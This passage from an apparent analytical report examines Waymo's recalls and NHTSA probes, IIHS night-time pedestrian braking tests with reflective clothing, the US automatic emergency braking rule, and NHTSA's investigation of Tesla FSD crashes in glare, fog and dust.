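The evidence is most favourable for the chains. The collision on 11 December 2024 happened after the new software was released but before it had reached every car, and the filing does not identify which version that car was running. The collision could therefore be a failure of the new software or the last failure of the old software.

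The nine collisions that Waymo added to NHTSA's original seven took place within 287 days. At that rate, about four more would have occurred in the 137 days between the end of the rollout and the filing in May 2025, but the filing lists none. If the list is complete, the chance of such a gap would be about 2% if the collision rate had not improved. The dates therefore support Waymo's claim that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions, but they do not show that it eliminated the problem.

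NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, after 14 months. By then the agency had 367 reports, including 109 about crashes and one about an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. NHTSA credited Waymo's two recalls for poles and barriers. *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, describes the outcome as a finding of no systemic safety violations, but it cites the 22 incidents and 17 collisions from the start of the case.

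The freeway repairs did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the later recall filing, which lists at least eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but within days three cars entered lanes marked as closed by cones. California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

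The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and has no final remedy yet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 events. The June update may still have prevented many other entries, and judging it fairly would require knowing how many closures the cars met before and after it. But 11 entries in six weeks are too many to consider the problem solved. If there were none between late June and the end of September, the case also shows that three months without an entry is weak evidence of a fix.

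The school-bus recall arose from a fault introduced by a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how Waymo's software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software applied these new predictions to a long-standing, unchanged rule against blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

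Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Cars continued to pass stopped school buses in Austin, where the NTSB is investigating incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, among others. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether an earlier repair was adequate. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished the update.

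That does not show that the original fault survived. The fix may have corrected how cars give way to buses but left other causes in place. In one Austin case, a car stopped behind a school bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still extended. If the operator told the car to proceed, no change to the prediction software would have prevented it. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA will examine the causes as well as the remedy.

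Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools are closed for much of the summer and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. It would be much better to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered and what share they passed illegally.

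Some repairs may also be too narrow. Five months after the update for towed pickups, somebody filmed a Waymo car in Phoenix repeatedly leaving its lane while following a trailer carrying a tree. NHTSA added the video to its list of incidents and asked Waymo how the software treats normally stationary objects that are moving. The cause may have been quite different from that of the pickup collisions. Still, there are many kinds of unusual load, and software that has learned to handle one will not necessarily handle another.

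One of the November 2026 recalls resembles the Tempe failure more closely. A Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then something temporarily hid the officer and there was a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally assume that an officer hidden by a passing van is still there and that the last instruction still applies. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

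### What the average crash rate covers

None of this contradicts Waymo's main claim that its cars crash much less than people do. Rivers cites the company's September 2026 figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In December 2025, Waymo claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Both figures come from Waymo, and Rivers doesn't give the mileage or method behind the 95%.

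NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* records that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, the total would have reached about 220 million by September 2026, although a comparison with human drivers need not use all of those miles. The quality of the comparison also depends on which crashes count as serious and on whether the human drivers used the same kinds of road. Police records miss many minor human crashes, so comparing serious ones is usually more reliable.

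Even a small number of crashes can support a strong claim. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same miles and Waymo's cars had two. Waymo's count could easily have been one or four by chance, but the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would still run from about 82% to 99%. If Waymo's figure is based on similar numbers and a fair human benchmark, its cars are much safer on average than human drivers.

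On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume*. A human driver might have braked sooner, or might have hit the child harder. Comparing many similar cases could show whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than human drivers in this situation, but one collision cannot.

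But an average crash rate is little help in finding a particular rare failure. Suppose that for one mile in a million, the car is 100 times as likely as a human driver to have a serious crash. Those miles add only 0.01% of the human crash rate to the car's own, so a 95% reduction becomes 94.99%. The failure does little harm overall, which supports Waymo's case, but nobody could detect it from the average. Failures that have not yet caused a crash, including the reported entries into closed lanes and those behind the 12 school-bus citations, do not affect the average at all.

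The average crash rate also depends on where the cars drove. Public freeway rides began only in November 2025, so a rate based mostly on city streets was poor evidence of how the cars would handle freeway construction zones.

Another risk is that cars sharing software can fail in groups. Seven cars entered the Bay Area construction lanes on one day. In the example with 40 human crashes, one additional serious crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 92.5%, and seven would lower it to 77.5%.

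## Track tests: reflective clothing and the US emergency-braking rule

On a test track, engineers can drive the same car at the same dummy many times and change only the lighting or the dummy's clothes, which investigators of a real crash can rarely do. In a study released in January 2025 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, two of the three cars tested never braked for a dummy wearing reflective strips. Track tests are also the basis of a US rule that will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars.

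### Three cars and four outfits

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h (25 mph) at night while an adult-sized dummy crossed in front of it, from the near side of the road in some runs and the far side in others.

The dummy wore plain black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. The crosswalk lighting was 0, 10 or 20 lux, and federal guidance recommends 20. The cars used low beams with every combination of clothing and lighting, and also high beams with the plain black clothes on the unlit road. The researchers tested each car in 26 set-ups. They ran each set-up up to three times, but stopped after two if both runs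 produced almost a full stop or both produced almost no braking.

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of its 59, and the Subaru in one of its 53. The table shows the average speed reductions from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Outfit | Added light | Honda | Mazda | Subaru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | none | 0% | 30% | 100% |
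| Black | 10 lux | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| Black | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| Black, with high beams | none | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | none | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 10 lux | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | none | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 10 lux | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Reflective strips | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |
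| White | none | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| White | 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| White | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |

The strips gave the clearest result. At 20 lux, the Mazda lost an average of 84% of its speed when the dummy wore plain black, and none when the same clothes had strips. The Honda's figure fell from 39% to zero. Neither car slowed for the dummy with strips at any light level or from either side of the road. Each car probably made about a dozen of these runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

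The smaller differences are much less certain. Each figure averages at most six runs, so changing one run from a full stop to no braking would shift it by at least 17 percentage points. The Honda seems to have done worse with the white outfit when the light increased from 10 to 20 lux, but one or two failed runs could account for that. The researchers ran no statistical tests because they had only three cars, which behaved so differently from one another.

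The Subaru performed best, but its one failure was probably worse than the institute's release suggests. According to the release, the car reduced its speed by more than 80% in that run, but 82% is its average for all runs with strips at 10 lux. If each set-up required two successful runs, the 26 set-ups took 52 runs, and the Subaru's 53rd made up for the failure. That would make the failed run one of five with strips at 10 lux. For four full stops and one failure to average 82%, the car must have lost only about 10% of its speed in the failed run, in a set-up where it otherwise stopped. This fits the paper's overall average of 98% for the Subaru, which would have been above 99% if the car had lost 82% of its speed in the failed run.

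### Why the strips might defeat a detector

Reflective material returns light towards its source, so it looks bright to a driver, who sits just behind the headlamps. Strips on the wrists, knees and ankles also show how the limbs move. People can recognise a walking human from a few such moving points, an ability psychologists call biological motion perception.

A detector that examines each image separately cannot use that movement. It depends on shapes and contrasts like those in its training images. At night, a person in black with bright strips may appear as a few short, separate bars. Kidd and Spivey similarly suggest that the software may have registered a "segmented form" instead of a complete person. They conclude that the hardware is inadequate or that the detection algorithms are "too brittle" to handle variations in appearance.

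These explanations are conjecture because the researchers had no access to the software's object lists. They recorded each car's speed and position and filmed the road and the dashboard. The detector may have missed the dummy completely, given it a label that did not trigger braking, or detected it only intermittently, never long enough to pass a persistence gate. All three faults would produce the same zeros in the table.

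The result is more puzzling because two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras. These must be the Honda and the Mazda, because the Subaru's system uses a pair of cameras. Thin strips on clothing should hardly change a radar echo, so the radar probably detected the dummy in every outfit. If it did, the echo alone was not enough to trigger braking, perhaps because the software also required the camera to identify a pedestrian. The Subaru may have done better because two cameras can measure the distance to a solid object without first recognising it as a person. Testing these explanations would require the cars' internal records, or at least runs with the same strips in random places on the body.

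The result also does not show that these cars fail to detect road workers. Workers' reflective strips are usually on bright orange or yellow fabric, which may keep the outline of the body visible. Kidd and Spivey leave testing such clothing to future research. That test should be a priority because road workers and emergency crews rely on this clothing when they stand close to traffic at night.

The institute's president, David Harkey, said that some carmakers needed to adjust their systems. According to the release, carmakers were already working on night-time performance because IIHS ratings had begun to emphasise it. The release includes no reply from Honda or Mazda. The work on night-time performance was not finished by late 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that, in preliminary tests, 2025 models still had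 trouble avoiding contact consistently in low light. The announcement does not mention clothing, so it does not show whether newer software handles reflective strips better.

### A 27% reduction that leaves out dark roads

Crash records, like the track tests, show that pedestrian AEB works poorly in the dark. According to IIHS, the systems reduce pedestrian crashes of all severities by 27%, but their effect on dark roads is negligible. The estimate comes from a 2022 study, so it covers older cars than the three tested on the track.

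The overall 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes overstates the effect on deaths, because most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 document that introduced the US rule, 77% of pedestrian deaths and about half of pedestrian injuries happen in dark conditions. Suppose half of all pedestrian crashes happen in the dark and AEB prevents none of them. It must then prevent 54% of daylight crashes to reduce the total by 27%. If it prevents the same share of daylight deaths, it prevents only about 12% of all pedestrian deaths. The real figure may be higher, since NHTSA's dark conditions probably include lit streets, where AEB can help.

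Few pedestrians wear reflective clothing, so it cannot explain much of this weakness. The results for plain black clothes are more relevant. On the unlit track with low beams, the Honda did not slow at all and the Mazda lost less than a third of its speed. High beams helped both cars, which suggests that a lack of light is a large part of the problem.

### The scenes in which a car must stop

Congress ordered an AEB rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. It applies to new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. The agency expects it to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. The table summarises the collision tests in the government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

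| What is ahead | Test car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with some driver braking | day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with some driver braking | day |
| Car braking at 0.3–0.5 g from the same speed, 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h, with and without driver braking | day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | day and dark |
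| Adult crossing quickly from the left | 10–60 km/h | day |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | day |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | day and dark |

The car passes only if it does not touch the other vehicle or the dummy. In the tests with driver braking, a robot presses the pedal about a second after the collision warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g, and the AEB must add any further braking needed. Tests in the dark are run separately with low beams and high beams. The system must also work at speeds up to 145 km/h when the obstacle is a vehicle and 73 km/h when it is a pedestrian, but the rule has no collision tests at those speeds.

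This is far stricter than the voluntary pledge under which carmakers first made AEB standard. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system could satisfy the pledge by cutting 10 mph from the car's speed in a 25 mph test. That car would still hit the vehicle in front at 15 mph.

The institute's runs with black clothes, low beams and no added light closely resemble the rule's dark crossing test. The Honda and the Mazda would very probably have failed that test at 40 km/h, and the rule's test speeds go up to 60 km/h.

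### The scenes in which it must not brake hard

Two more tests check for needless braking. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying flat on the road. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, similar to one NHTSA's researchers used when they investigated Freightliner trucks. In the other, the car drives at the same speed between two parked vehicles whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 metres apart. A car 1.8 metres wide has about 1.35 metres to spare on each side.

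The car may brake in these tests, but automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. Testers run the tests with and without driver braking because AEB can also strengthen a light press on the pedal, so a false alarm could turn gentle braking into an emergency stop.

The limit applies to peak deceleration, not its duration. A car that slowed at 0.24 g for three seconds would lose 7 m/s (16 mph) and stay within the limit. A driver behind who took 1.5 seconds to react would lose more than 10 metres of following distance. Many of the slowdowns that Tesla owners reported were about this large, so a car could pass the test and still brake for no reason, alarming its driver and using up much of the gap behind.

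The two scenes also miss some kinds of false alarm. They contain no people or moving vehicles, so they cannot reveal braking caused by wrongly predicting how a person or vehicle will move, as when Zoox's cars braked for riders beside them. Both take place in daylight, although the rule's pedestrian tests include darkness. A carmaker could therefore lower the confidence threshold at night to detect more pedestrians, and the tests would not measure the resulting increase in false alarms. In the street images that Taylor and colleagues analysed, false alarms were most common at night.

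### The carmakers' objection

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, argued that the rule's no-contact requirement would cause needless braking and more rear-end crashes. Toyota and Volkswagen made similar arguments. NHTSA's reply to their petitions, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), sets out both sides.

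Part of the objection follows from the physics. At a steady deceleration of 9 m/s², a car travelling at 40 km/h must start braking 0.6 seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle. At 80 km/h, it must start 1.2 seconds before, and four times as far away. The software therefore has to decide to brake when the object is smaller in the image and there is more time for the danger to pass without braking. Toyota pointed out that no system can determine what the driver ahead intends. Volkswagen added that a pedestrian may change course and avoid the collision without any braking.

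The Alliance also submitted a simulation in which a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid the child emerging from behind parked cars. It argued that a human driver following behind could not react that quickly. This shows why an emergency stop can be dangerous, but the car in the simulation brakes for a child who is actually in its path. As NHTSA replied, the simulation is not evidence that cars meeting the rule would more often brake when nothing is in the way.

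NHTSA called the objections largely speculative and said that nobody had supplied data on how much false alarms would increase. The agency had no such data either, and its analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same as in existing cars. It argued that the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs, so a moderate increase in rear-end crashes could not make the costs exceed the benefits. By that estimate, the harm from additional false alarms would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits for that to happen.

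That answers whether the rule is better than no rule, but Toyota and Volkswagen proposed a milder one that would allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA estimated that this change would cause an additional 2,192 minor, 31 moderate and 3 serious injuries among pedestrians each year, and one more death. The fair comparison is between these casualties and the harm from any false alarms the milder rule would avoid.

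Allowing contact at up to 10 km/h would probably avoid very few false activations, because it would let the software wait only 0.02 seconds longer before braking. A car braking at 9 m/s² loses its last 10 km/h in 43 centimetres, a distance it covers in 0.02 seconds at 80 km/h. Lower test speeds, which the Alliance also requested, would make a much greater difference.

The objection holds for any given detector, but a better detector can reduce both misses and false alarms. In IIHS tests cited by NHTSA, the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024. Carmakers can evidently improve quickly when a test rewards it. But without matching counts of false alarms, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better detection and how much from cars braking more readily.

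The carmakers also wanted a car to pass if it avoided contact in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused, mainly because a machine operates the brakes, so there is no human variation to allow for. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of five would pass a five-out-of-seven test about 85% of the time, but would complete seven runs without contact only 21% of the time.

### A rule on hold

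The Alliance for Automotive Innovation challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the group calls the standard "practically impossible with available technology" and prefers the European approach, which accepts a less severe collision where the car cannot avoid one. The court paused the case in February 2025 at the government's request. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026).

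On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 date still applies until the agency adopts the proposal. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In 2024 the agency considered the deadline achievable, partly because one car already came close to meeting the requirements. That car avoided contact in every collision test except three of the five with a braking car ahead, where it hit the target at about 5 km/h or less.

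NHTSA is now also asking for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking, which it lacked when it rejected the carmakers' objection. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay that further imperils the safety of all who use our roadways". If NHTSA's estimate of lives saved is right, the delay would lead to more deaths, though fewer than the rule would prevent in two full years, because cars already have some form of AEB and the benefits grow only as new cars replace old ones.

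### Situations that are not on the list

Passing the tests is good evidence of how a car will behave in situations that differ from the tests only in ways the tests vary. For example, a car that stops from 30 and 60 km/h will probably also stop from 45 km/h. The rule lets NHTSA choose any speed within a range, any following distance from 12 to 40 metres and many kinds of lane marking, so a carmaker cannot pass just by tuning its software to a few fixed runs.

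Appearance is harder to cover in this way, because clothing has no natural scale from easy to difficult. With no added light, the Mazda did better with the reflective jacket than with the black outfit, but at 20 lux it did worse with the jacket. Tests with the darkest and brightest clothes would not have predicted its failure with black clothes and bright strips.

The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating, one level below the top, in the institute's earlier night-time test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. That rating was a poor guide to how it performed with different clothing. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design narrowly for them, and recommend varying the clothing. The rule could specify a set of outfits and let NHTSA choose any of them, much as it does with speeds. Carmakers would then have to prepare for the whole set, though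 their systems could still miss a pedestrian wearing something else.

The false-alarm tests support much weaker conclusions. Each approach lasts five seconds, so even 100 runs would amount to about eight minutes of driving toward the same two scenes. The rule also forbids testing under bridges or overhead signs, where several truck drivers reported needless braking. NHTSA concedes that the two tests are "certainly not comprehensive" and relies on defect investigations for everything else. Investigations can examine any situation, but they begin only after needless braking has happened on the road. The truck investigation was still open after three years.

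Records from cars in use would be more informative. If cars stored data on every automatic braking event, carmakers and NHTSA could count needless stops per million miles and compare models. In 2024, NHTSA discussed requiring data storage as an alternative to the false-alarm tests, but the rule does not include that requirement.

The collision tests also exclude rain, fog, smoke and driving towards a low sun, and they require clean sensors. The rule requires the car to detect when obstructed sensors stop its AEB from working properly and to warn the driver. Carmakers asked for a test of this function, and NHTSA refused in 2024. The November 2026 proposal would add one.

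## Tesla in glare, fog and dust: failing to notice that the cameras cannot see

NHTSA's braking tests leave out fog and low sun, but since October 2024 the agency has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software performs in such conditions. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It has relied on cameras alone since Tesla began dropping radar in 2021. The agency has identified nine crashes in poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. It suspects that the software either failed to detect that the cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver too late.

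### How a dazzled camera produces a clear road

A camera facing a low sun still produces an image. The detector processes it as usual, finds nothing that scores above the confidence threshold, and outputs an empty list. The planner receives the same empty list when the road is clear, so without some further signal it treats the road as clear and the car keeps going.

Glare hides objects by reducing contrast. Suppose the back of a car has a brightness of 80 units and the road around it 100, a difference of 20%. Sunlight scattered by a dirty windscreen adds 900 units to both. The car is now at 980 and the road at 1,000, a difference of 2%. If the sensor's maximum reading is 950, it records both as 950 and the car disappears from the image.

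In fog and dust, contrast falls with distance. If *V* is the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains, the share left at distance *d* is about e^(−3d/V). When *V* is 150 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 37% of its contrast and one 100 metres ahead keeps 14%. Cameras in such weather often lose sight of only distant objects, which is harder to recognise than total blindness because the nearby road still looks normal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes the cameras as "essentially blind" in these conditions, which is often an overstatement.

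Losing a vehicle that the software was already following can be worse than never detecting it. Adaptive cruise control normally returns to its set speed when the lane ahead clears. If the software loses track of the car in front when it enters a dust cloud, the software may speed up towards the car. The public documents do not show whether this happened in any of the crashes.

The planner should also give an empty list much less weight when visibility is poor. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a stationary vehicle in the next 100 metres of the lane. If the detector finds 99% of such vehicles in clear air, an empty list lowers the chance to 1 in 100,000. If glare reduces that detection rate to 20%, an empty list lowers the chance only to 1 in 1,250.

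### Checking the image itself

Degradation detection is a separate check on whether the sensors can still see well enough for driving. It assesses image quality instead of looking for objects. When it finds a problem, the software can warn the driver, slow the car or hand back control.

This check can make the same two errors as an obstacle detector. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks about two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It requests the size of their training sets, the number of examples containing fog, glare or dust, the cut-off points, and the counts of false positives and false negatives. Both versions therefore appear to be learned classifiers. A cut-off that is too low would produce warnings when the cameras can see well, and drivers would soon ignore them. One that is too high would let the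 car drive into a dust cloud without warning.

The affected part of the image can also be very small. In a camera with 30 pixels per degree, a car 100 metres ahead covers about 800 pixels, less than a thousandth of a one-megapixel image. A low sun appears just above the horizon, close to distant traffic in the image, so glare can hide that car while the rest of the image stays sharp. A check on average image quality would miss this. Software could anticipate some glare from the time and the vehicle's own position and heading, but it cannot predict a dust cloud this way.

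### Nine crashes

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the investigation, which covered four crashes and about 2.4 million cars. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured one.

The alleged defect also became more specific. In 2024 NHTSA described it as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, and in 2026 as a failure to detect the reduced visibility and warn the driver. The 2026 version may be easier to prove, because the agency has to show only that the software should have recognised the poor visibility in time, not that a camera could have seen the obstacle.

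According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the second stage of the investigation, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier warning would count as an effect even if the driver did not act on it, and Tesla apparently does not think the update would have made a difference in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars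 had received it. NHTSA's concerns cover the detection "both as originally deployed and later updated".

How early a warning must come depends on how far the cameras can see. The table gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within its detection distance. It assumes that the car brakes at 6 m/s², and that software starts braking 0.4 seconds after detecting the obstacle or a driver starts braking 1.5 seconds after an alert.

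| Detection distance | Highest safe speed, software brakes | Highest safe speed, driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 37 mph | 27 mph |
| 60 m | 55 mph | 43 mph |
| 100 m | 72 mph | 60 mph |
| 150 m | 90 mph | 77 mph |

A car travelling at 70 mph in fog cannot stop in time if its cameras first detect a stopped vehicle at 60 metres, even if the detector works perfectly at that distance. The car has to warn the driver when visibility falls, before there is anything to detect. It could also slow down automatically, but then every false alarm from the degradation check would cause a needless slowdown. NHTSA asks Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses.

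A supervising driver is a weaker backup here than in most situations, because fog and low sun impair people's eyes too. People usually realise that they cannot see and slow down, but only if they are watching the road. NHTSA's letter says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency is asking Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It is also asking whether 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk overstate what the system can do, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

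The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and the agency is examining six more incidents that may be related. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths, but redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn about the causes.

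Nine crashes also do not give a crash rate. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in fog or glare, so even a full answer would not show FSD's crash rate in those conditions or whether human drivers do better.

### What NHTSA asked, and what Tesla answered

In one of the July letter's 24 requests, NHTSA asks for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. The request covers the sensors Tesla used from 2020 to 2026. Some of those cars had radar, so a complete answer would allow a comparison of cameras and radar in the same conditions. It also asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all.

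NHTSA has also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether a feature called direct photon count would have improved detection. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, reports that Tesla described the feature on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the neural network receives the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a finished picture. Preparing a picture for display often reduces thousands of brightness levels to 256, which can erase a difference as small as the 2% in the glare example, while raw data would preserve it. But no software can recover detail from a pixel that has already reached its maximum, and fog and dust weaken the contrast before the light reaches the lens. The feature could therefore help with some glare but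 do little about fog or dust.

NHTSA also wants the emails, test records and data behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency considers it relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) predicts that the document "almost certainly" analyzes situations that radar detects and cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but the contents are not public. The related records matter because the document could also be one team's argument that others at Tesla tested and rejected.

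Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". The answers on detection distances were still due in August.

Much of what Tesla submits may stay secret. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to protect its marked answers "in perpetuity", saying that competitors could copy its technology and "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear the brand. Another answer, from 2025, has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) sought the same protection for data on 22 reported incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought it for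 data on eight.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

A second kind of sensor helps most when it works in conditions where the first fails. Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog and dust with little loss, and sunlight does not blind it. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark and fairly well in glare, but fog and dust scatter its beams much as they scatter visible light. Radar is therefore the more useful addition for most of the conditions in NHTSA's investigation.

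Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, reports that Musk said in October 2026 that hard-to-see pets limit Tesla's robotaxi service at night. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*, quotes the phrase "grey kittens". Lambert argues that lidar and radar handle this problem. Lidar would help, but with beams 0.2° apart, it would get only about six points from a kitten 20 centimetres long and 15 centimetres tall at 20 metres. Radar would probably help less, because a small, soft animal gives a weak echo. Tesla can avoid darkness by limiting its hours of service, but fog or dust can appear in the middle of a trip.

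The main argument against a second sensor is that it will sometimes disagree with the first. In messages to Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, Musk wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. Tesla engineers had reportedly warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

In the earlier example, suppose radar returns an echo from 90% of stopped vehicles, but also on 5% of clear stretches because of bridges and signs. If the camera and radar err independently, the chance that a vehicle is in the lane when the camera has detected nothing is as follows.

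| Radar | Clear air | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| Not fitted | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| No echo | 1 in 950,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Echo | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 70 |

If a 1% chance of an obstacle justifies braking, the car should trust the camera and ignore the radar echo in clear air, but brake in glare. Software that does not recognise the glare will use the clear-air figure and drive on, so radar provides its full benefit only if the software also detects when the camera is degraded. A rule that requires both sensors to agree before braking, which the Honda and the Mazda in the clothing tests may have used, gives no protection when the camera is dazzled.

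The example also supports part of Musk's complaint. In glare, the car would brake on about one clear stretch in 20, and 69 out of 70 of its stops would be needless. Ignoring the radar would prevent these needless stops, but the car would then hit some of the vehicles that the radar had detected.

With a better radar that returned a false echo on only 0.1% of clear stretches, an echo in glare would mean a 42% chance of a real vehicle, and needless stops would be 50 times rarer. Musk agreed in principle, writing that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Lambert replied that it did, and says Musk did not respond to that point. More information cannot make decisions worse on average if the software weighs it correctly, so Musk's claim depends on the radar being poor or the software weighing its data badly. Both may have been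 true of Tesla's cars in 2021, but neither is a permanent reason to use cameras alone.

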